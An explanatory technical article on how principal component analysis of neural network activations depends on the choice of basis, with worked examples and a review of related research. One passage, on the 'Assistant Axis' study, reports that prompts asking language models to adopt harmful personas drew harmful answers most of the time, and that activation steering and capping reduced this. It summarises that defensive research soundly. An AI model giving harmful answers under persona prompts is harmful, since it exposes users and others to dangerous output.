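# Principal components of neural network activations, and how the choice of basis affects claims of shared representations

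## Activation spaces, axes and principal components

Artificial neural networks process an input through layers of simple units. For each input, such as an image or a sentence, every unit produces one number, its activation. A layer of 4,096 units therefore turns each input into a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, the layer's activation space. A thousand inputs give a cloud of a thousand points, and researchers usually mean the arrangement of this cloud when they speak of the network's representation of the inputs.

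Networks that learn the same task from different starting points often perform about equally well. Whether they also represent their inputs in the same way depends partly on the axes used to describe each network's activations, which can be treated as a cloud of points. A popular choice is principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that goes back to Karl Pearson and Harold Hotelling and finds the directions in which a cloud of points spreads most. Other choices give different dimensions for the same cloud, so the same two networks can appear to share their dimensions under one choice and differ under another.

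### The activation matrix and its native axes

An activation matrix X has one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of p units. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks using their activation matrices, X and Y, for the same inputs. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y belong to the same image, but the columns are not matched, and the two matrices may have different numbers of them. The paper also centres each column by subtracting its mean, which moves the cloud of data points to the origin without changing its shape.

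A basis is a set of axes that gives every point exactly one list of coordinates. The activation matrix comes in the native basis, which has one axis per unit. In *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis*, Shlens (2014) points out that such a starting basis reflects how the data were collected, and that people rarely ask why they should keep it. In his example, a camera records an object at the position (2, 2). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same position is 2√2 units along one axis and 0 along the other.

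A pair of very small networks shows what is at stake. Network A has two units whose activations, a₁ and a₂, vary independently over the inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Network B also has two units, and its activations are those of A turned by 45 degrees:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₂ − a₁)/√2.

An input at (2, 2) in A is at (2.83, 0) in B. The distance between any two inputs is the same in both networks. However, b₁ has a correlation of only 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both a₁ and a₂, and no unit of B correlates more strongly with any unit of A.

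### Principal components: directions and scores

PCA starts from the covariance matrix C = XᵀX/(n − 1), a p-by-p table with the variance of each unit on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of units elsewhere. Projecting the points onto a direction v of length 1 in activation space gives the values Xv, whose variance is vᵀCv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that maximising this variance leads to the equation Cv = λv. The first component is therefore an eigenvector of C, a direction that C stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The next component is the direction of greatest variance among those orthogonal to the first, and so on until no variance remains. These variances, in descending order, form the eigenvalue spectrum.

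Their worked example is a set of 88 fossil teeth with nine measurements each. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and gives all nine measurements weights of the same sign, so it represents overall size. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, which is an aspect of shape. Two numbers per tooth therefore capture 95.5% of the variance in the nine measurements.

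In practice software gets everything at once from the singular value decomposition, which factors the centred matrix as

X = U S Vᵀ.

Each column of V is the direction of one component and lists how much each unit contributes to it. The columns of US are the scores, which are the inputs' coordinates along those directions. S is diagonal, and squaring a diagonal entry and dividing by n − 1 gives the variance of one component. When a layer has more units than there are inputs, centring leaves at most n − 1 components with nonzero variance, so 500 images yield at most 499 such components in a layer of 4,096 units.

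In work on activation spaces, a principal component is a direction. Jolliffe and Cadima, writing for statisticians, use the name for the scores and find the other usage confusing. The distinction matters when comparing two networks. A direction is a weighted combination of one network's units, so it has no meaning in a network with different units. The scores are a list with one number per input, so one can directly correlate the lists from two networks given the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues give a visual example using the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They plotted the images on the first two components of one layer in each of two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, and gave each image the same colour in both plots. The two arrangements look alike, although that is a judgement by eye about two components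 in one pair of networks.

PCA does not determine the sign of a component, since v and −v serve equally well, or the directions of components with equal variances. *Seven confluence principles*, a statistical comparison of methods from chemistry, gives the general rule that if two or more eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the subspace they span gives equally good ones. Networks A and B both have the identity matrix as their covariance, so every direction has variance 1 and PCA does not favor A's native axes over any others. On a finite sample, PCA would still return specific directions, but chance fluctuations in the sample would determine them.

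### What rotation and rescaling do to the components

A rotation replaces X by XQ, where QᵀQ = I. Here the term includes reflections and permutations (reorderings of the units). Rotations preserve all distances between points. Isotropic scaling multiplies every direction by the same number, which preserves the ratios between distances. Anisotropic scaling multiplies different directions by different numbers, which changes the shape of the cloud. All of these are special cases of an invertible linear map, which replaces X by XM, where M is any square matrix that has an inverse. Each such M can be broken down into a rotation, a scaling along the axes and another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues conclude from this that a similarity measure unchanged by rotations and by rescaling individual features is unchanged by every invertible linear map.

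Rotation does not change the scores. Substituting the decomposition gives XQ = U S (QᵀV)ᵀ, so U and S stay the same and only the directions change, from V to QᵀV. For example, if we raise the variance of a₁ to 4 before rotating A into B, each unit of B has variance 2.5 and the covariance between them is −1.5. Neither unit of B resembles a₁ very closely, but PCA undoes the rotation as long as the variances differ. Here, PCA on B finds variances of 4 and 1, and the scores on its first component are the activations of a₁, up to sign.

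Rescaling single units, however, can change the components. If the first unit in each network of the original pair, with equal variances, is doubled, the first component of A lies along a₁ and the first component of B along b₁, and their scores correlate at 0.71. Neither network had a leading component before, and the rescaling gives them leading components that differ from each other. Jolliffe and Cadima describe the same effect for ordinary measurements, noting that switching one variable from metres to inches changes the components, while a common change of scale for all variables does not. Many analysts therefore standardise first, dividing each column by its standard deviation. This removes the dependence on units of measurement, but the resulting components have no direct relation to those of the raw data.

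The scale of a unit's activations in a neural network can be partly arbitrary. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Doubling the bias and all the incoming weights of such a unit while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but it doubles one column of the activation matrix and changes the principal components. Kornblith and colleagues would object that training does not choose scales at random. In linear models, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions of greatest input variance, and networks with different starting weights develop similar large components. On their view, a measure that ignores scale discards meaningful information. Variance is therefore informative about a trained network, even though the function the network computes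 does not determine it.

Whitening removes scale most completely, by rescaling the data until every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) describes the PCA version as a rotation onto the principal components, followed by division of each score by the square root of its eigenvalue. It also shows that there are infinitely many whitening procedures, because white data stay white under any further rotation. Networks A and B are both white, which is why PCA could not tell their axes apart. If an invertible linear map connects two networks, then after both are whitened they differ only by a rotation. Canonical correlation analysis, a standard comparison method, uses this fact.

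### Why unit 17 has no counterpart

It is tempting to line up two networks with the same architecture unit by unit, since each has a unit 17 in the same layer. The number is only a label. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, give the argument for a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and η is a nonlinear function acting on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Because η treats every unit alike, reordering before or after it makes no difference, and

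W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x).

The reordered network computes the same function. A layer with 96 units has 96! such orderings, about 10 to the power 150.

Training does not favour one ordering of units over another. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) proves that, when the initial weights in each layer are drawn independently from one distribution, a network is equally likely to end up in any reordered version of a given solution. The random seed for the initial weights therefore determines which unit learns which feature. Some architectures break this symmetry. Bürgin and colleagues discuss residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output coordinate by coordinate, and networks with some connections missing.

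Reordering units does not explain all the differences between seeds. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. They matched each unit with its most correlated unit in another network. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at close to 1 and the worst at about 0.3, so some features in one network had no single-unit equivalent in another. Li and colleagues suggest that two networks may cover the same subspace with different numbers of units. For example, one may have six filters for human faces and the other five, so any one-to-one pairing leaves one unit unmatched.

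The proof for reorderings does not extend to rotations in general. Rotating activations by 45 degrees before applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately gives a different result from rotating them afterward, so the native axes could be special. Whether they are special in trained networks has to be tested experimentally. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, find that they are to a modest degree in language models.

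### Three meanings of a shared representation

Researchers who say that two networks share a representation may mean that the same information can be recovered linearly from both, that the distances between inputs are the same in both activation spaces, or that the same individual axes appear in both.

Y is linearly recoverable from X if there is a matrix M such that XM reproduces Y. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) justifies this standard on the grounds that whatever a linear readout can extract from a layer is readily accessible to the layers just downstream. Network B meets the standard perfectly, with M equal to the 45-degree rotation. The standard is lenient, however, because M can amplify a direction that carries a millionth of the variance. If a layer has more units than there are inputs, M can usually fit anything, so the result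 counts only on inputs that weren't used to fit M. Recoverability can also hold only one way. For example, a network that kept a₁ and dropped a₂ would be recoverable from A, but A would not be recoverable from that network.

Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, define the geometry of a representation as the full set of pairwise distances between the responses to a set of stimuli, so two representations share a geometry only if those distances match. The usual test, Procrustes alignment, looks for the rotation that best maps one cloud of responses onto the other. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) restricts its alignments to rotations because a general linear map can absorb differences of scale and reshape the covariance. A and B have exactly the same geometry. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that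 geometry does not specify how the information is spread over the neurons. A few selective neurons can produce the same distances as a large population in which every neuron responds a little to everything.

The claim that networks share axes is the most demanding of these, because it allows only a reordering of the units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, use "convergent basis hypothesis" for the idea that networks arrive at similar single-unit responses. Under the contrasting "arbitrary basis hypothesis", networks share a subspace and a geometry, but their axes are randomly rotated. They score two networks of equal size by the average correlation between units under the best one-to-one matching. A and B score 0.71, so each unit accounts for half the variance of its partner.

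*Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) applies unit matching, Procrustes alignment and linear prediction to the same networks. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) fits reorderings, rotations with one overall scale, and unrestricted linear maps to models of text and of images. Every reordering is a rotation and every rotation is a linear map, so the least-squares fit never gets worse as the permitted maps become more general. This means that a good linear fit is not evidence that the same axes recur across networks.

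Correlations ignore the scale of each unit. Two more networks, C and D, illustrate this. They are copies of A and B, respectively, with the first unit multiplied by 10.

| Compared with A | Linearly recoverable | Same distances, up to one overall scale | Best correlation between single axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | fully | yes | 0.71 |
| C | fully | no | 1.00 |
| D | fully | no | 0.71 |

C keeps A's axes and loses its geometry, while B does the reverse.

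With only two units, a rotation of this kind can lower the best match to 0.71 but no further. In larger layers, the best match can fall much lower. If a layer has 1,024 independent units of equal variance, a rotation can make every unit of the new network correlate with every unit of the old one at 1/32 in absolute value, or about 0.03, while preserving all distances between inputs.

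## Why researchers use principal components as units

Researchers use principal components as units because their scores, unlike the activations of single units, stay the same when the activation space is rotated. Components also merge redundant signals, rank directions by variance and seem to match the order in which networks learn.

### From neurons to directions

Researchers first tried to explain image networks mostly by studying single neurons. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this approach to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the individual neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system. The approach became harder to justify when researchers found that many neurons in these networks respond to several unrelated features.

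Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, looked for directions in the activations of InceptionV1, an image classifier. They recorded its activations on a million photographs and applied PCA and three other methods. They then generated images for points along each direction and judged by eye how the images changed from one end to the other.

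To test PCA against a known answer, Dey and colleagues built a bank of 28 edge-detecting filters that varied in frequency, angle and phase. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle. Independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for statistically independent signals, recovered all three. In the first layer of InceptionV1, PCA found five of the seven dimensions the researchers expected, and ICA found all seven. They suspect that PCA missed the angle because its directions must be orthogonal, a constraint that ICA does not have.

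### Redundant units

Principal components also have the advantage of being orthogonal. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) scores components so that each dimension comes from an orthogonal basis rather than from "potentially redundant neurons".

Suppose a layer has 100 units, each with variance 1. Sixty of them carry copies of one signal, and the other 40 each carry an independent signal. A second network shares only the copied signal. If we count units, 60% of the layer is shared. PCA merges the copies into one component with variance 60 and leaves 40 components with variance 1, so only one of the 41 dimensions is shared. Both figures are correct, because the one shared dimension carries 60% of the variance.

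However, the number of components is sensitive to noise. If each copy also has a little noise of its own, the layer has 59 more components with small but nonzero variances. A study that gives every component equal weight would then find one shared dimension in 100.

### Truncation

Keeping the first k components preserves more variance than any other projection onto k dimensions. This lets researchers replace thousands of units with a short list of components and report exactly how much variance they have discarded.

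There is some evidence that a few principal components can capture what matters for a network's performance. *Principal Component Networks* (2020) applied PCA to a network's hidden activations and found that a subspace of about 50 dimensions was critical for generalisation (performance on new inputs). The most useful directions appeared early in training. But the paper attributes some high-variance directions to overfitting, so high variance does not guarantee that a direction is useful.

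A low-variance direction can still be useful. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* found that information about natural scenes extends across the whole variance spectrum of brain activity, over nearly four orders of magnitude of dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions after alignment. An analysis limited to the leading components would have missed most of this information. The finding concerns brains, but researchers who keep only the leading components of a network's activations also assume that the discarded directions carry little useful information.

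### The order in which networks learn

The theoretical case for components starts with linear networks, which have no nonlinearity between layers. Consider one with a single hidden layer and whitened inputs. The correlations between its inputs and the desired outputs break down into modes, each of which pairs an input pattern with an output pattern at some strength s. The network represents a mode by the product a = uv, where u is a weight in the first layer and v is one in the second. Gradient descent on the squared error (s − uv)²/2 changes u at the rate v(s − uv) and v at the rate u(s − uv). If u and v start out equal, then

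da/dt = 2a(s − a).

A mode's strength, a, grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off at s. Starting from a small value ε, it takes about (1/s) ln(s/ε) units of time to come within ε of s. With ε = 0.001, a mode with s = 10 takes 0.92 units of time and a mode with s = 1 takes 6.9. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) worked out these dynamics, and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) adds that in a shallow network the learning time depends only weakly on s.

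The hidden activations have variance u² = a along each mode, so in this simple network the principal components with the greatest final variance are also the ones that gradient descent learned first.

Real inputs are not white, meaning that their principal components differ in variance. In *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) prove that in a sufficiently wide linear network with L layers, the error along an input component is multiplied by about 1 − μdL at each step early in training, where μ is the learning rate and d measures the variance of that component. The network therefore learns components with more variance faster. The same ordering appeared in their experiments with five-layer linear networks and disappeared when they whitened the images.

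Convolutional networks, the standard nonlinear design for images, showed a weaker version of the effect. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 of them on small photographs of mammals and tested them on images reduced to their first 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 principal components. Accuracy with 1 or 10 components peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fell, while accuracy with 100 or 1,000 kept rising. The networks therefore relied on the largest input components early in training and learned to use others later.

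Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extend the theory that networks learn increasingly complex solutions to a general class of networks. But networks do not always learn components one at a time. In *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026), a network that compressed and reconstructed simulated magnets learned the leading components of its data mostly at the same time. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) leaves open whether learning stays sequential when the modes influence one another.

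The order in which modes are learned also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, analyse a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that DeepSeek used for its V4 language model. This simplified form gives every active direction of a weight update the same size, so all modes grow at the same speed and the weakest finish first. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds, however, that the noise from training on small batches restores Muon's bias towards simple solutions.

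### Are components the natural basis?

The conference abstract *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2026) uses learning order to argue for principal components over neurons as units. Chen and Bonner trained ResNet-50 models, a common type of image network, on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a large dataset. They computed the principal components of the fully trained network's activations and projected the activations from every training epoch onto these fixed axes.

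The components with the most variance were almost fully developed after one epoch. Those with less variance converged gradually, some only in the final epochs. Single neurons did not split into groups that developed early and late. The pattern also held when Chen and Bonner added spatial constraints that made units with similar functions cluster together. They conclude that components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for understanding how a network learns and represents visual features.

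However, final variance defined the axes, and this choice could produce some of the ordering by itself. Suppose that the activations at an early epoch equal the final ones plus independent noise with variance 1 in every direction. The network is then equally far from its final state along every axis, so it has no learning order. For a component with final variance λ, the correlation between its early and final scores is

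√(λ/(λ + 1)).

This is 0.995 for a variance of 100, 0.71 for a variance of 1 and 0.10 for a variance of 0.01. The large components look finished and the small ones look undeveloped, although all have the same noise.

The same calculation can make the neurons look alike. If a network has two neurons whose axes are at 45 degrees to components with variances of 100 and 1, each neuron has variance 50.5, and its early and final activations correlate at 0.99. Principal components have the most unequal variances of any set of orthogonal axes, so a measure that depends on variance will tend to separate them more than it separates neurons. How much this matters for the ResNet-50 result depends on how Chen and Bonner measured development, which they do not specify in the abstract. Variance would affect a correlation with the final scores, but in this example the absolute distance from those scores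 would be the same along every axis.

Other studies show how PCA can impose an order. *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (2023) also took its axes from the end of training, but for a network's weights. It found that training amplified variance mainly along the leading axes. This has to happen if the initial weights vary about equally in all directions, because the axes with the most final variance are then the ones along which variance grew most. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) found that the path of a ResNet-50's weights through training, viewed along its principal components, closely resembled that of a random walk.

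Axes that do not depend on the final network give better evidence for an early start. Hacohen and Weinshall's input components are fixed before training. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) recomputed the components at every step and found that the first one explained most of the variance in the layers of a ResNet-110 from about step 30. But the paper links such components to a few dominant images, so a component can appear early and explain most of the variance without describing most of the data.

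The check with spatial constraints changes the network but defines the axes in the same way. A more direct test would take the axes from an early epoch, or compare the measured order with the order that equal noise in all directions would produce. Even if the order is real, two components with similar variances would develop at similar times, and so would any rotated mixture of the two. Learning order can therefore support a division into high-variance and low-variance subspaces, but it is weak evidence for particular axes within them.

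### Components of a language model's personas

PCA is no longer the main way to break down activations in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the computations inside networks. Sharkey and colleagues explain that PCA cannot find more directions than a layer has dimensions, while networks may represent more features than that. Many researchers therefore now use sparse autoencoders. PCA remains common for summarising a few hundred chosen vectors. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), for example, applied it to 171 vectors for different emotions. The first component ran from terrified to optimistic and explained 26.7% of the variance, close to the roughly 27% in the original study. The second ran from calm or subdued emotions to agitated ones and explained 13.4%.

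In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study the characters that language models can play. They compared three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the same 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Each model answered 1,200 prompts per role, and another language model graded how fully each answer adopted the role. The researchers then averaged the middle-layer activations over the successful answers, separately for full and partial role-play, which gave 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

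The researchers subtracted the mean vector from each model's set of vectors, then ran PCA. Covering 70% of the variance between roles took 4 components for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. On ordinary chat responses, the role components covered 19.4% to 33.6% of the activation variance, so this "persona space" is a small part of what the models represent.

Directions have no common meaning across models, so Lu and colleagues measured how closely each role vector in a model pointed along a component. This gave them a list of numbers over the same roles for every model, and they then correlated these lists between models.

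| Component | Similarity across the three models |
|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 for every pair |
| Second | 0.89 for Qwen and Llama, below 0.61 with Gemma |
| Third | 0.56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma |

The first component had bards and ghosts at one end and reviewers and consultants at the other. The models' default "Assistant" character lay close to the professional end, but at intermediate positions on the other components. A second analysis, using 240 character traits instead of roles, also gave similar first components, with correlations above 0.81. But all three models received the same roles and questions, and a list with fewer fantastical characters might well produce a different first component, so the agreement depends partly on the list.

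For most of their causal tests, Lu and colleagues used the default Assistant activation minus the average of the full role-play vectors, which they called the Assistant Axis, instead of the component itself. Its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model, or an angle of less than 45 degrees. Adding this vector to the activations, known as steering, made harmful answers less common when prompts asked the models to adopt harmful personas. Without steering, such prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time. Steering in the opposite direction made the models more likely to abandon their Assistant identity, and extreme steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

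They also tested a gentler intervention, activation capping, which changes an activation h only when its projection onto the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama at once reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

Steering with the first component had similar effects, but capping along it was less effective against the harmful prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, a related model, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference vector for other models because the first component may not have the same meaning in each. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the Assistant and its personas with sparse autoencoders, also defines its axis by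 a difference of means.

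## When a component does not match anything the network computes

PCA returns components for any data, and its output doesn't show whether they correspond to anything the network uses. It uses only the covariance matrix, which can be the same for very different datasets. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, show three datasets with identical principal components. The first is a single elliptical cloud, which PCA describes completely. The second consists of several clouds and the third is the outline of a dinosaur, and PCA reveals neither the separate clouds nor the outline.

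### Mixed features

Suppose a layer encodes two independent features, f₁ and f₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, along directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1 that are 60 degrees apart. The activations are

x = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂,

and their covariance matrix is C = u₁u₁ᵀ + u₂u₂ᵀ. Multiplying C by u₁ + u₂ gives (1 + cos 60°)(u₁ + u₂), and multiplying it by u₁ − u₂ gives (1 − cos 60°)(u₁ − u₂). The principal components therefore lie along the sum and the difference of the two directions, with variances 1.5 and 0.5. Their scores are proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, and each correlates with each feature at only 0.71 in absolute value.

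If f₁ measured how clearly a photograph shows an animal and f₂ how clearly it shows an outdoor scene, the images with the highest scores on the first component would show animals outdoors. The second component would range from landscapes without animals to pets indoors. Both components would be easy to label, but the labels would not name features the layer encodes.

The angle between the two features' directions also determines whether their sum or their difference is the first component. In a second network with the same two features 120 degrees apart, the cosine is −0.5, so the difference has variance 1.5 and the sum has variance 0.5. The scores on the two networks' first components are then uncorrelated, although a linear readout can recover both features from either network.

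Unequal variances reduce the mixing. If f₁ has variance 9 and the angle is again 60 degrees, each component's scores correlate with one feature at 0.98. But the second component must still be orthogonal to the first, which puts it 33 degrees away from u₂. So although its scores measure f₂ well, its direction is a poor guide to how the layer encodes f₂, which matters to anyone who wants to steer the network along that direction.

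Dyer and Kording suggest dropping the requirement that components be orthogonal, as independent component analysis does. That works only if the features are not normally distributed. With two normally distributed features, infinitely many pairs of directions would produce the same distribution of activations, so no analysis of the activations alone could find the right pair.

### Nearly equal variances

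At 90 degrees, the two features would tie in variance, and PCA could not single out their axes, just as it could not for networks A and B. Exact ties are rare in trained networks, but near ties cause a similar problem because researchers estimate the covariance matrix from a limited sample of inputs.

The Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970 limits how far the estimated components can stray. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a convenient version. Let Σ be the true covariance matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Σ̂ be the estimate. If θ is the angle between the true and estimated versions of component j, then

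sin θ ≤ 2‖Σ̂ − Σ‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The norm in the numerator is the largest error in the estimated variance along any single direction. The denominator is the eigengap, the difference between the component's variance and the closest variance of any other component. A component is stable if the estimation error is small compared with this gap.

Suppose the four largest variances are 10, 5.1, 5 and 1, and the estimation error is 0.1. The first component has a gap of 4.9, so it can be off by at most 2.3 degrees. The second has a gap of 0.1, so the theorem only bounds the sine of its angular error by 2. A sine never exceeds 1, so this bound does not limit the error. A sample covariance of 0.1 between the second and third directions would turn both by 32 degrees.

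Yu and colleagues also state the result for a group of components, where only the gaps at the edges of the group matter. In the example, the estimated plane of the second and third components can tilt from the true plane by at most about 4 degrees. The plane is therefore well determined even though its individual axes are unreliable, and rotating the estimated axes within it can bring them close to the true ones.

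Near ties in variance affect comparisons between networks even with unlimited data. Suppose the features ranked second and third have variances of 5.1 and 5 in one network, but 5 and 5.1 in another. The features then swap ranks, and comparing components by rank would show no similarity between the two networks' second components, or between their third. Something like this may explain part of the disagreement that Lu and colleagues found between the second and third role components of their language models. Comparing the subspaces spanned by the first few components would show whether the models differ in content or only in how PCA divides that content into components.

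Truncation can have the same problem. If we kept two components in the example, we would include one with variance 5.1 and drop one with variance 5, so the retained subspace would depend on the sample. Keeping one or three would be safer.

Gaps also tend to shrink further down the spectrum. If the variance of component k is proportional to 1/k, the gap after the first component is 1/2 and the gap after the hundredth is 1/10,100. The estimation error would have to be about 5,000 times smaller for the theorem to give component 100 the same guarantee as component 1. This is pessimistic, because the bound depends on the largest error in any direction, including directions that hardly affect component 100. Researchers can measure how much a component actually moves by rerunning PCA on resampled or split sets of inputs.

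### Waves without an oscillation

When inputs have a natural order, such as time or position, PCA often produces wave-shaped components from data that contain no oscillation. Shinn named these patterns "phantom oscillations" in 2023. Dyer and Kording, commenting on that work, explain that the patterns arise when signals change smoothly or are shifted relative to one another. Slow waves capture most of the variance in a smooth signal, so PCA finds them because it maximises variance.

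The clearest case is a random walk, in which a point moves by an independent random step each time. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* works out its components for a walk of n steps in a space with many more than n dimensions. The scores are eigenvectors of the table of inner products between the positions at different times. Apart from effects at the ends, the inverse of this table has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side. Applying it to a list of numbers u gives, at step t,

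2uₜ − uₜ₋₁ − uₜ₊₁.

If uₜ = cos(ωt), this equals 2(1 − cos ω)uₜ, so a cosine wave is an eigenvector. The original table has the inverse eigenvalue, 1/(2(1 − cos ω)), which is largest for the slowest waves. The scores on component k follow cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

6/(π²k²).

The first component thus accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, although the walk has no preferred direction. The first score moves steadily from one extreme to the other. The second moves from one extreme to the other and back, and plotting it against the first gives a parabola. A simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched these curves. The same curves also appear when the walk has momentum or when a force pulls it back towards a centre.

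This is a serious problem for comparisons between networks. The leading components of two independent random walks of the same length have almost the same scores, up to sign, so the correlations between those scores would be close to 1 or −1. Dyer and Kording point out more generally that many different signals have similar low-frequency profiles, so unrelated datasets can yield similar components.

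In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, each layer adds an update to a running total, so activations can behave like a random walk from one layer to the next. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions plots of layer-by-layer activations in which people saw one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. A random walk produces both curves. In the comments, one reader warns against dismissing such curves as artifacts, because if a process really does develop in stages, the turning point of the second component can line up with the midpoint of that development. The curve alone is not enough to tell a random walk from a staged process.

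Shifts in time create extra components in a different way. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers a population of neurons that all carry one bell-shaped signal z(t), where neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small delay or advance τᵢ. To a first approximation, its response is

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

Without the shifts, the responses would lie along a single direction. The second term adds another direction, along which activity follows the slope of the signal, rising and then dipping. Larger shifts add the second derivative, which has one more peak or trough. In recordings from a somatosensory working memory task, the second and third components closely resembled these derivatives of the first, and the paper concludes that these two components were probably artefacts.

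*Quasicyclic Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives a similar demonstration with 100 curves built from shifted copies of a pulse. The first six ordinary components had complicated shapes that revealed little about the data, while a version of PCA that allows for shifts recovered the pulse. Methods designed to find rotation can also mislead. In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev and colleagues (2019) simulated neurons that fired one after another, 1 millisecond apart. When the starting time differed between two groups of trials, one such method, a relative of PCA called jPCA, produced circles.

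Symmetry can also produce waves. If the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, the components are waves regardless of what the data represent. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) shows this for physical systems on a regular grid, where the eigenvalues correspond to the strengths of the waves in the sampled configurations.

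Phantom components, which do not match anything the network computes, can arise in ordered data such as video frames, word positions, layers, training steps and numbers, but not in a set of unrelated photographs in arbitrary order. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, where they studied a network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei from their numbers of protons and neutrons. The network has a learned vector for each number, and these vectors formed a helix when projected onto the first three principal components. They argued that the helix was not a phantom, partly because phantom components each have a single frequency, with lower frequencies explaining more variance, whereas their components also separated even from odd numbers.

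Kitouni and colleagues also set all but the first k components to zero and passed the result through the rest of the network. A small number of components recovered most of the network's accuracy. This shows that the leading subspace contains the information the network needs, but a phantom pattern could pass the same test if the network's vectors changed smoothly with the number of protons. In a later and more convincing experiment, they fitted a helix to the vectors and changed its shape. Stretching it shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it sharpened the downward arcs in the predictions. The helix therefore describes something that affects the output, though they fitted it to the part of the projection that looked most like a helix.

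### An easy feature and a hard one

Even a stable component that matches a real feature can mislead, because variance does not measure how much a network relies on a feature. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this on tasks they fully controlled. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and a four-layer network had to report two independent features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which can't be predicted from only three of them. The network learned both features and made no errors on new inputs.

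They then used each feature's value to predict the activations in the penultimate layer and measured how much of the variance it explained. Both features had the same role in this layer, since the network only had to turn the activations into two yes-or-no answers. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

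For a feature that is present in half the inputs, the explained variance grows with the square of the distance between the average activations with and without it. A tenfold difference in variance between two such features is therefore about a threefold difference in distance. An output weight three times as large for the feature with the smaller distance can make up for this, so the network can be equally accurate on both.

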